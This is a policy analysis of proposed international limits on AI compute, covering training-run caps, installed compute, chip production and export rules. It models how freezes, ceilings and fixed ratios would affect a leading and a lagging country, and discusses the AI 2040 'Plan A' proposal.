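| Aguirre | 100,000 H100s | 3.5×10^26 FLOP | 289 days |

In practice, the cluster ceiling is much stricter than the accompanying limit on training runs. Under Miotti and colleagues' ceiling, a developer would need about four years to repeat the training of Grok 4. Both proposals also require licences for much smaller clusters, starting at 100 H100s in Miotti and colleagues' proposal and 1,000 in Aguirre's.

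Several existing sites exceed at least one of the proposed limits. Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100e, has 11 times the capacity that Aguirre would allow. Alibaba's Zhangbei site is also over Aguirre's limit. Huawei's center in Inner Mongolia is under that limit but has eight times the capacity that Miotti and colleagues would allow.

None of this limits the national total. The leader could divide its 10 million H100e into 1,000 clusters of 10,000 and keep building more. The smaller clusters could serve as many customers as before and run thousands of research experiments. Conversely, a national ceiling of 10 million H100e would allow a single cluster nine times the size of Colossus 2.

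A ceiling on cluster size also depends on keeping clusters separate. If a developer could link ten clusters of 10,000 H100s without losing speed, it could train as large a model as on one cluster of 100,000. Some proposals, including Aguirre's, therefore restrict the bandwidth between chips. As developers learn to train over slower connections, that restriction will have to tighten.

### The American country allocations of 2025

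States have never agreed to limit their installed compute. The closest precedent is an American export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued on January 13, 2025. Under it, eighteen close allies could buy as many advanced chips as they liked, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Every other country received a fixed allocation.

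The allocation was 790 million TPP, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is about 50,000 H100s, which CSIS says would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. The allocation covered all of 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year would have had to wait until 2028 for more. A government could double it by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

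The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, called these figures "installed base allocations". But BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that it would count exports from January 1, 2025, so chips that a country already had did not matter. The rule was really a three-year limit on imports. It also left out several large categories:

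- Small orders of up to about 1,700 H100e per company per year did not count. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that a buyer could set up several shell companies and order that many through each. It suggested a threshold of 300, doubling each year for three years.
- Companies from the middle group that met strict security standards got separate allowances, which started at about 100,000 H100e for 2025 and rose to 270,000 the following year and 320,000 the year after that. One such company could therefore have held six times its country's basic allocation.
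- Approved companies from the United States and its close allies could build in the middle group without using up the host's allocation. American ones had to keep at least half of their AI compute at home and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

Every country in the middle group had the same cap, whatever its size. India and Yemen each had a limit of 50,000 H100e, and the Carnegie Endowment expected India to reach it quickly.

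A limit is written in TPP so that the amount of compute it allows stays the same as chips improve. CSIS objected that the caps would shrink, because 50,000 H100s would become 13,200 GB300s and then about 6,400 chips of a typical 2027 model. The number of chips would fall, as would the country's share of a growing world total, but the amount of compute would not.

The allocations alone would not have kept these countries from reaching the frontier. CSIS says the rule defined the frontier as 10^26 FLOP of training compute and was meant to keep these countries at least a generation behind it. A country that put all 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have trained a model with that much compute in 58 days. The framework needed its separate restrictions on the largest data centers to prevent this.

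The framework was never tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The framework's design is also an imperfect model for a treaty. The United States could count chips through its own export licences because it controlled the supply, but this wouldn't work for chips that China makes for itself.

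### Plan A: let compute grow and control its use

Some people who want to slow AI down would let the stock of chips keep growing. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), from the AI Futures Project, presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a year-by-year story. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, summarises its design in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them all into data centers that each side can audit. AI companies keep training and selling models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time. AI research is public. In the mid-2030s, progress pauses at about the level of the best human experts, and the world uses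 these AIs to work on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend).

The plan limits what people may do with chips much more tightly than how many they may have. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes a supplement on compute in which the stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and about 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040. There is eventually a cap. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, countries agree to let production grow no more than fourfold a year, and the American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100e, 500 times what the imaginary leader has.

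One reason to allow so much compute is that developers can make models stronger with either more compute or better algorithms, and using more compute is probably safer. Developers with plenty of chips can use very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read. If chips are scarce, developers have more reason to switch to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that nobody can read directly.

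A hidden site with a fixed number of chips can benefit from legal projects' progress by stealing their algorithms. If that progress comes mostly from hardware, the site gains little, because spies can't copy a data center.

In Plan A, AIs make countries much richer and governments share the gains with their citizens, which gives everyone a reason to keep the deal. A freeze on installed compute would give up much of this growth, so *Plan A by AI 2040* considers a nearly complete pause probably less stable.

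### The danger of a large stock

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, is sympathetic to Plan A but thinks that it stores up "dry tinder". His calculation goes as follows:

1. The world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040.
2. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.
3. If the deal collapses in 2033, the explosion is therefore 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than it would have been before the deal. In 2040 it is about 600 times faster.
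4. An explosion that would have taken a year takes two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

The second step is uncertain. The group's simulations of a tenfold cut in compute gave a range of 3.5 to 8 rather than a single value of five, so the 2033 explosion could take anywhere from six days to a month. The figure for 2040 is little more than a guess, because it applies the same rate to a 10,000-fold increase, far beyond what the simulations covered. Whatever the exact numbers, chips that serve customers under the treaty can do AI research as soon as it ends, and many more companies and countries would have enough of them to try.

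Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada, within American reach. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending encrypted permission. If one side cheated, the other would shut down the cheater's chips and destroy its data centers.

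Davidson doubts that a government would carry this out. Nuclear deterrence works as long as neither side fires, whereas here the victim of a violation has to strike first, knowing that it will lose its own data centers in return. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the robot industry to stop the cheater from rebuilding. China would also come out of the exchange relatively weaker. Under Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in cold storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If only those chips survived, America's advantage would go from about 2:1 back to 10:1.

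Even a member of the Plan A team sees a substantial chance that the deal will collapse. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, they put the chance that a secret project would produce AI better than top experts before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then at "more like 50%".

How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly make things worse. If the risk is 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, building a huge stock could be a terrible mistake. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may not be the main source of risk, that people would know more about alignment by the time the deal failed, and that nobody would be forced to go at full speed. The extra time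 and the freedom to go slower help only if alignment research has gone well and the racing countries choose to hold back, which seems a lot to rely on.

Davidson leans towards starting instead with a ban on new data centers and chip factories while algorithms improve slowly. He concedes that this gives up the safety advantages of larger models and that algorithms are likely to leak to secret projects. But a mistaken freeze is easier to undo than mistaken growth. Governments can lift a freeze and build more data centers, although that takes time, whereas to reverse growth they would have to persuade owners to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

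## What does a limit on chip production restrict?

Governments could limit how many AI chips factories make each year to stop a country's stock of them from growing. Owners could still use all their existing chips to do training runs of any size, run any experiment and serve as many customers as they like. The limit would only affect how many chips they have in later years.

### How companies make an AI chip

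An AI chip usually passes through several companies and countries:

1. A designer such as Nvidia, Google or Huawei draws up the circuits.
2. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Each wafer yields many dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. TSMC does this for Nvidia, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, does it for Huawei.
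3. Memory makers stack memory chips on top of each other to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM).
4. A packaging plant joins the dies and the memory into one unit. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies with eight stacks of HBM.
5. Server makers mount the packages on boards and build them into racks.

The most obvious limit is on packaged chips, which inspectors can count and test for speed, but it would let a country stockpile parts and assemble them as soon as it left the agreement. Huawei has already built up such a stockpile, though for a different reason. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls. At two dies per chip, that is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, or 1.1 million H100e, which is more than the imaginary laggard's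 whole stock.

China also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and full enforcement of American restrictions on HBM. A treaty that announced a production limit months in advance would encourage the same rush, so it should probably count dies and memory stacks from the day of signing.

A limit on wafers would apply earlier in production, but foundries use the same production lines for other products. SMIC's most advanced lines make phone processors as well as Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues put the capacity of these lines at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Only a small part of this goes to AI, but all of it together could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. A limit on all wafers would therefore restrict the phone industry too, while a limit on AI dies alone would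 leave SMIC able to switch its other capacity to AI dies quickly.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the best place for a second count, since few companies make it and most of it goes into AI chips. Memory makers can convert ordinary production lines to HBM, though this takes time and special tools.

Whether the limit counts chips or computing power matters as much here as it does for installed compute. If a treaty fixed the number of chips made each year and new chips kept getting 44% faster annually, factories would ship about six times as much computing power per year after five years.

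### Whose output counts

Nvidia, an American company, designs the H200. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, with memory that comes mostly from South Korea, and the buyer may be in Texas or Shanghai. A treaty could assign the chip to a country in at least three ways.

Counting chips by where they are fabricated would assign most of the world's output to Taiwan and very little to the United States, so an American limit would restrict almost nothing. Taiwan would need its own limit, and China does not recognise Taiwan's government. The count would also change as TSMC builds more factories in Arizona.

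Counting chips by the designer's headquarters would assign Nvidia's and Google's chips to the United States wherever TSMC makes them. American export controls already use a similar test. In November 2026, the United States tightened its rules for foundries and packaging companies that handle advanced chips from unapproved designers. These companies must presume that such chips are restricted data-center chips, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), their options for showing otherwise depend partly on where the designer or its parent company is based. A designer can evade this test by ordering through a shell company, as Patel and colleagues say Chinese buyers have done at TSMC.

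Counting chips by the buyer's location would track installed compute most closely, but a cap based on that count would limit deliveries rather than production. The count would also be wrong when chips end up somewhere else. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China.

For an agreement between the United States and China, the location of the designer's headquarters is probably the most workable test to apply at the factory, but the treaty would still need a separate rule for trade.

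### How long the stock takes to respond

Suppose that factories add the same capacity P every year, that owners retire a fraction r of the stock S, and that the country doesn't trade in chips. The stock grows while P is larger than r × S and shrinks while it is smaller. It stops changing when the two are equal:

P = r × S, so S = P ÷ r

The imaginary leader has 10 million H100e, makes 8 million a year and retires 20% of its stock each year. If it holds production at that level, its stock grows towards 40 million H100e (8 million ÷ 0.2), four times what it has now. If it halves production, the stock still doubles, to 20 million. To keep the stock at 10 million, it has to cut production by 75%, to 2 million a year.

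Each year, the stock closes a fifth of the remaining gap to its final level, so it takes about three years to get halfway. The table shows the leader's stock in millions of H100e. The second column assumes production keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for recent chip sales.

| Years from now | Production grows 2.5-fold a year | Production stays at 8 million | Production falls to 2 million | Production stops |
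|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 33 | 21 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 76 | 25 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 461 | 30 | 10 | 3.3 |

A freeze on production makes no difference in the first year and a modest one in the second. By the fifth year, the stock of chips is about 15 times smaller than it would have been. A freeze is therefore a good way to prevent a huge stock in the 2030s but a poor response to a danger a year or two away, since even a complete stop leaves the leader with 64% of its chips after two years.

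The growth in the second column may be a little too fast. TSMC expected in January that its AI business would grow each year until 2030 by a percentage in the mid-to-high 50s, and its chief executive said in July that the figure was rising (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in chip prices per FLOP at 30% a year. Together these figures suggest that output grows about 2.2-fold a year, which would give the leader roughly 300 million H100e after five years.

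### How long chips last

The assumed retirement rate of 20% a year means chips last five years on average, and the stock levels off at yearly production multiplied by that average life.

There is little good evidence on how long AI chips actually last. Phillips-Robins and Tan say only that chips last for several years. They point out that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the United States tightened its export controls in 2023. Most of the world's AI compute is less than two years old, which is too new to show how long it will last.

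Owners retire some chips because they fail and others because a newer chip would make better use of the same power and floor space. A production limit weakens the second reason, because when new chips are scarce, owners have more reason to repair old ones and keep them running. The limit would therefore probably lower the retirement rate.

If the leader retired only 10% of its chips a year, constant production would eventually bring its stock to 80 million H100e instead of 40 million. The difference would appear slowly, with the stock reaching about 39 million after five years, compared with 30 million at the higher retirement rate. Slower retirement makes a larger proportional difference if production stops completely, because the leader would then still have 5.9 million H100e after five years instead of 3.3 million.

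A treaty could require owners to destroy an old chip for every new one they install. That would remove the uncertainty about how long chips last, but it would amount to a limit on installed compute.

### American and Chinese output

The gap between the United States and China is much wider in chip production than in installed compute. In its aggressive scenario, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In its median scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips, and the computing power it produces falls from under 3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 1% by 2027.

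Huawei's share falls in both scenarios even though it makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025. Nvidia also makes more chips each year, and its chips improve much faster. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones at the end of 2025, and the Council on Foreign Relations expected them to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. One reason for the gap is that American and allied export controls keep SMIC from buying the tools for newer manufacturing processes.

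Patel and colleagues have a higher estimate for 2025 than the median scenario, but a much lower one for 2026:

| Huawei's output of AI chips | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | no estimate |

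The low figure for 2026 assumes that Huawei has used up its foreign HBM and can't smuggle in more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Smuggling or faster progress at CXMT would raise that number. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of less than 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 is consistent with the low figure, with smuggling, or with faster progress at CXMT.

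Patel and colleagues think Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had had enough memory. China's low output therefore reflects American export controls as well as the state of its own industry. A treaty that froze each country's production at its present level would commit China to the low output that those controls helped cause. China plans to produce much more. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James 2026) describes a draft plan to run 80% of a national network on Chinese chips, though the memory shortage could also hold back that plan.

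A freeze would also worsen China's position in installed compute. Much of its present stock is imported. If imports stopped and both countries held production constant, the ratio of their stocks would rise from roughly 10:1 towards the ratio of their output, 25:1 or more.

### The H200 rule

The January 2026 US rule on H200 sales is the closest existing example of limiting a flow of chips by a fixed ratio, though it applies to exports rather than production.

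The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licences for chips up to about the level of the H200. For each product, the total computing power that the exporter sends to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, measured in total processing performance (TPP). Both totals run from the product's first American shipments to the date of the licence application.

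Because the ratio is cumulative, it doesn't limit sales in any one year. If American customers had bought 4 million H200s since the launch, Nvidia could apply to sell 2 million to China immediately. If Americans then moved on to newer chips, the ceiling would stay at 2 million. The rule also doesn't cover the chips China makes or already owns. Two million H200s would exceed China's entire existing stock, which Epoch AI's January figures imply is 1.5 million H100e.

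The exporter must also certify that making chips for China won't take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

Few of the AI chips that the United States had licensed for China had arrived by the summer of 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026, which are recorded as approved but not shipped. In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of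 each company's allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

The main obstacle by then was the Chinese government. In early November, it was withholding approval for large-scale imports, which left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips presumably use up part of what the ratio allows without adding to the compute in mainland data centers.

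On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on October 25. At the H100's release price of $34,000, that is about 70,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 in Hong Kong probably weren't part of that quarter's sales.

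The 50% limit appears to still be in force after the export rule of November 2026, though Nvidia is shipping nothing under it. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes includes new controls on remote access to chips and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule, but doesn't mention the limit.

### Restricting compute instead of algorithms

Plan A would let compute grow and try to hold back algorithmic progress. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan proposed the reverse, called "Plan A*". Governments would keep many of Plan A's other measures but heavily restrict the supply of compute. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The commenter thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. Tom Davidson would prefer to start with a similar measure, a ban on new data centers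 and chip factories.

The comment doesn't explain its estimate of 15 to 30 years, but the AI Futures Project's simulations allow a rough check. In them, a tenfold cut in compute makes the takeoff about six times slower. Suppose that dangerous AI would otherwise be two years away. With a 15-year delay, the same progress would take 17 years, or 8.5 times as long. If the effect scales smoothly, that would require cutting compute to about a sixteenth of what it would be without a limit. A 30-year delay would require cutting it to about a thirty-fifth.

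A production limit can create a gap that large, but it takes more than two years. In the leader's case, a freeze takes about five years to leave the stock at a fifteenth of what it would otherwise have been, and a complete stop takes about three. Most of the dangerous progress could happen before then. The estimate of 15 to 30 years is more believable if governments start early, or if they also stop companies from using existing chips for AI research.

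The effect of a chip limit also depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. One participant in the discussion guesses that about 90% of it does, in which case scarce chips would slow that progress considerably. Another expects researchers to find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would also restrict the publication of research. If that person is right, no limit on chips would be enough by itself, though a smaller stock of chips would still make such a discovery less dangerous.

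### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

A limit on AI chips gives people a reason to use other chips instead. Plan A estimates that someone would need to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. Scott Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten essay that the Chinese government might just manage this, but not in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips.

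The danger would grow if AI made the economy boom and factories produced far more consumer electronics. Plan A therefore proposes further measures if consumer production seems on course to reach about twice its present level. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s. Alexander describes two options, which governments could combine:

- Under cap-and-trade, governments set a maximum for the total output of consumer chips and issue permits up to that amount. Manufacturers buy and sell the permits, so buyers in effect pay a tax that rises with demand.
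- Manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Redesigned chips need no permits, and factories can make any number of them.

Alexander expects manufacturers to choose the redesign, so any tax would be brief and nobody would need a licence to own a laptop. This seems reasonable for Plan A, in which legal AI chips are plentiful. But under a strict production limit, AI chips would be scarce and expensive, and companies would have a much stronger reason to use gaming cards instead. Governments might then need permits or redesigned chips well before consumer production doubled.

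### What a limit would cost

Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules on registration and inspection would raise the price of AI chips by perhaps a few percent. A limit on output would cost much more. AI chips bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue, according to Morgan. If TSMC had to cut its AI output by 75%, the cut needed to keep the leader's stock of AI chips constant, it would lose about a quarter of its revenue at present prices.

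However, demand already exceeds supply, so TSMC and Nvidia could recover part of the loss by charging more for each chip. Companies that already own many chips would also gain, because their hardware would become more valuable and new competitors would struggle to buy any. The rest of the loss would fall on people who would have used AI services run on the missing chips.

A freeze at the present level would cost the industry less at first, but the industry would lose the growth it is investing for. If TSMC's AI business grew 57% a year, it would be six times as large in four years. In July 2026, the company added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing its total American investment to $265 billion. The extra money is for four more factories. Under a production limit, TSMC would have to cancel them, leave them partly idle or make other chips there.

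Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of this loss. A treaty between the United States and China could not work without them, and they would probably expect compensation.

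## How do freezes, ceilings, ratios and headroom work on each quantity?

The same rule can affect training runs, installed compute and chip production differently. The table below applies each rule to each quantity, using the imaginary leader (10 million H100e, with 8 million more each year) and laggard (1 million, with half a million more each year). A fifth of each country's stock retires every year, and neither country trades. Each country's largest run so far used a tenth of its stock for 100 days.

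Each cell gives the leader's figure, then the laggard's, with the ratio between them in brackets. The ceilings, ratio and headroom amounts are only examples. The table assumes that both countries use everything the rule allows, which the laggard often couldn't do in practice.

| Rule | On runs: largest run allowed (FLOP) | On installed compute: largest stock allowed (H100e) | On production: stock after five years (H100e) |
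|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 3.5×10^27 and 3.5×10^26 (10:1) | 10 and 1 million (10:1) | 30 and 2.0 million (15:1) |
| Common ceiling: 10^27 FLOP, 5 million H100e, or 1 million H100e a year | 10^27 each (1:1) | 5 million each (1:1) | 6.6 and 3.7 million (1.8:1) |
| Fixed ratio of 5:1, with the leader held at its present level | 3.5×10^27 and 6.9×10^26 (5:1) | 10 and 2 million (5:1) | 30 and 5.7 million (5.3:1) |
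| Headroom of 50% | 5.2×10^27 and 5.2×10^26 (10:1) | 15 and 1.5 million (10:1) | 44 and 2.9 million (15:1) |
| Headroom of an equal amount: 10^27 FLOP, 2 million H100e, or 2 million H100e a year | 4.5×10^27 and 1.3×10^27 (3.3:1) | 12 and 3 million (4:1) | 37 and 8.7 million (4.2:1) |

### Freezes

A freeze on chip production widens the leader's advantage, even though both countries keep making as many chips as before. The leader's yearly output equals 80% of its stock and the laggard's only 50%, so the leader's stock grows faster. It reaches about 30 million H100e after five years, against 2 million for the laggard. The stocks then level off at 40 million and 2.5 million, a ratio of 16:1, which is the same as the ratio of their output.

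The real gap would widen more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. Suppose a treaty froze production at those levels and stopped all chip trade, with the United States starting from its January stock of about 11 million H100e and China from its 1.5 million. If 20% of chips were retired each year, the ratio would rise from 7:1 to about 23:1 in five years. This calculation is rough because it gives all of Nvidia's output to the United States and leaves out other designers, such as Google, but the gap would probably still widen with better figures.

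A freeze on installed compute keeps the ratio at 10:1 and lets each country only replace the chips it retires. The leader can add 2 million H100e a year, 75% less than it makes now, and the laggard can add 200,000, 60% less than it makes now. If the leader kept its factories running at full speed, it would have to scrap or export another 6 million H100e a year. A treaty that limited only the two countries' own stocks would not stop the leader from selling those chips to a third country.

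A freeze on training runs also fixes a ratio of 10:1, but only in the size of each country's largest run. At the start, each country has enough chips for about 36 runs a year at its own limit. If both keep making chips at the present rate, after five years the leader has enough for 110 runs a year and the laggard has enough for 73. If the leader's production instead grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have enough for about 1,700.

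The laggard could escape most of this freeze by putting its whole stock of chips into a single 100-day run just before the treaty set the limits. That run would use 3.5×10^27 FLOP, as much as the leader's largest. The laggard would have to stop serving customers for three months, but its limit would then match the leader's for as long as the treaty lasted. The leader could do the same and raise its own limit tenfold. Raising a limit on installed compute would be harder, because a country would have to buy the chips and keep them. Negotiators could prevent these last-minute runs from counting by basing the limits on runs that finished before the talks began.

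A freeze on training runs becomes easier to break as compute stocks grow, even if it holds AI capabilities still. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI while their compute keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it secretly resumed at the start of the pause. Catching up takes more than six months because the follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas, and this source disappears as the gap closes.

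After 24 months of the pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months. Its AI is no better than before, but it has 16 times as much compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research goes four times as fast. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any country, and the result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If production were frozen too, the follower would take five years to double its compute, and by the same rule its research would then be only 1.4 times as fast.

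### Common ceilings

A common ceiling on production closes the gap between the two countries' stocks slowly. If neither country may make more than 1 million H100e a year, both stocks move towards 5 million. The leader makes seven-eighths fewer chips than before, but it still has its old ones. The ratio of the leader's stock to the laggard's is 5:1 after one year, 2.6:1 after three and 1.8:1 after five. At that point the leader has 6.6 million H100e and the laggard 3.7 million. After ten years, the leader is still ahead by about a fifth.

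This assumes that the laggard doubles its output as soon as the ceiling takes effect, but a ceiling only permits it to do so. If the laggard kept making half a million a year, it would have about 2 million H100e after five years, and the leader would still be ahead by 3.3:1. Any further narrowing would depend on the laggard's factories, which the treaty does not improve.

A common ceiling on installed compute forces someone to act, and who that is depends on the level. At 5 million H100e, the leader has to give up half its stock, either by dismantling the chips at once or by stopping all production and waiting a little over three years for enough of them to retire. The laggard is allowed to grow fivefold, but its present output would never bring it above 2.5 million. To reach 5 million in five years, it would have to raise production almost immediately to about 1.4 million a year, nearly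 three times what it makes now.

A ceiling of 10 million H100e would in effect freeze the leader at its current stock and barely affect the laggard. A ceiling of 1 million would freeze the laggard and require the leader to give up nine-tenths of its stock, which would take about ten years through retirement alone. The leader could also meet a ceiling by selling its surplus to the laggard. The two have 11 million H100e between them, so a transfer of 4.5 million would leave each with 5.5 million without destroying any chips.

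Equal stocks would also leave each country less time to respond if the other broke the agreement. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

An equal limit on training runs may not restrict the laggard. Its largest run used 3.5×10^26 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would still allow it to train with almost three times as much compute. To reach the ceiling in 100 days, it would need about 29% of its compute stock. The leader has already completed a run 3.5 times larger than the ceiling and would have to scale back.

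A lower ceiling restricts the size of both countries' runs more evenly. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is about 1/350 of the laggard's largest run, so both countries would have to stop training models anywhere near as large as that run.

### Fixed ratios

A ratio alone doesn't limit total compute. If the laggard may have a fifth as much compute as the leader, and nothing limits the leader, both can grow indefinitely. To limit both, the treaty must also fix one country's level. In the table, therefore, the leader stays at its present level and the laggard may have a fifth of that.

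A ratio of output eventually becomes a ratio of stocks. Since each stock levels off at production divided by the retirement rate, equal retirement rates cancel out:

Leader's stock ÷ laggard's stock = leader's production ÷ laggard's production

The starting stocks eventually stop affecting the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader makes 8 million H100e a year and the laggard is allowed to make 1.6 million, a ratio of 5:1. From the present stocks, the leader's advantage falls from 10:1 to 5.3:1 in five years. If the laggard had started with no chips, the advantage after five years would be 5.6:1. If it had started level with the leader at 10 million, the advantage would be 3.5:1 and still growing. In all three cases the ratio moves towards 5:1.

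To keep the leader's present 10:1 advantage, negotiators would therefore have to choose an output ratio of 10:1, which would let the laggard raise its production from 500,000 to 800,000 a year. If they instead applied the 2:1 ratio in the American rule on H200 sales to all new chips, the leader's advantage would fall to 2.2:1 in five years.

They would also have to agree on what to count. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million, which is about 4:1 in chips but roughly 25:1 in computing power. A treaty that fixed the ratio at 4:1 in chips would sound like a large US concession but change nothing. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected to a reported cap of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the United Arab Emirates because it counted chips instead of computing power.

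In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP suggested keeping China's total compute to at most 10% of America's, based on a yearly assessment by the intelligence agencies. The total would include both the chips China makes and the chips it buys. The committee also asked for an "ever-widening gap". A 10:1 ratio widens the absolute gap as long as American compute grows, since the gap is always nine-tenths of the American total.

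The United States can enforce such a ratio only through its own sales. After one year without an agreement, the imaginary leader has 16 million H100e and the laggard 1.3 million, or about 12:1. The leader could then sell the laggard about 270,000 H100e before the ratio reached 10:1. The limit is below 300,000 because every chip sold also comes out of the leader's stock. If the laggard's own factories took it past 10% of the leader's stock, the leader could only stop selling or build more chips itself.

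A rule that only opens and closes the market, without limiting the size of each sale, can let the ratio fall far below the threshold. Suppose sales are open whenever the yearly estimate is above 10:1. The leader measures 12:1, opens the market and sells 3 million H100e before the next estimate, which lowers the ratio to about 4:1. The leader then stops all sales, but the laggard already has the chips, and the ratio takes about five years to rise above 10:1 again. Approving each licence according to what it adds to China's total, which the committee's letter also suggests, would avoid this.

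A limit that follows the other country's progress can also change what that country does. The Trump administration has considered allowing exports of better American chips as Chinese chips improve. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls this a "sliding scale", in contrast to the Biden administration's fixed threshold, which it calls "freeze-in-place". It points out that a sliding scale gives China an extra reason to support its own chipmakers, because their progress would push the United States to relax its controls further. Under the committee's 10% limit, by contrast, every chip China makes takes up room under the limit and so replaces an import.

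### How measurement errors spread through a ratio

If inspectors miss 300,000 H100e of the laggard's stock under a freeze or a common ceiling, the laggard has more than it should, but the leader's limit doesn't change. Under a fixed ratio, the same mistake also lowers the leader's limit. If the leader may have ten times as much as the laggard, its limit falls by 3 million H100e.

This gives the laggard two reasons to hide chips, since it can still use each hidden chip and each one lowers the leader's limit by ten. The treaty could instead set the laggard's limit at a tenth of the leader's stock, so that the laggard could not lower the leader's limit by hiding chips. The percentage error would be the same, but a mistake of 1 million H100e in estimating the leader's stock would change the laggard's limit by only 100,000.

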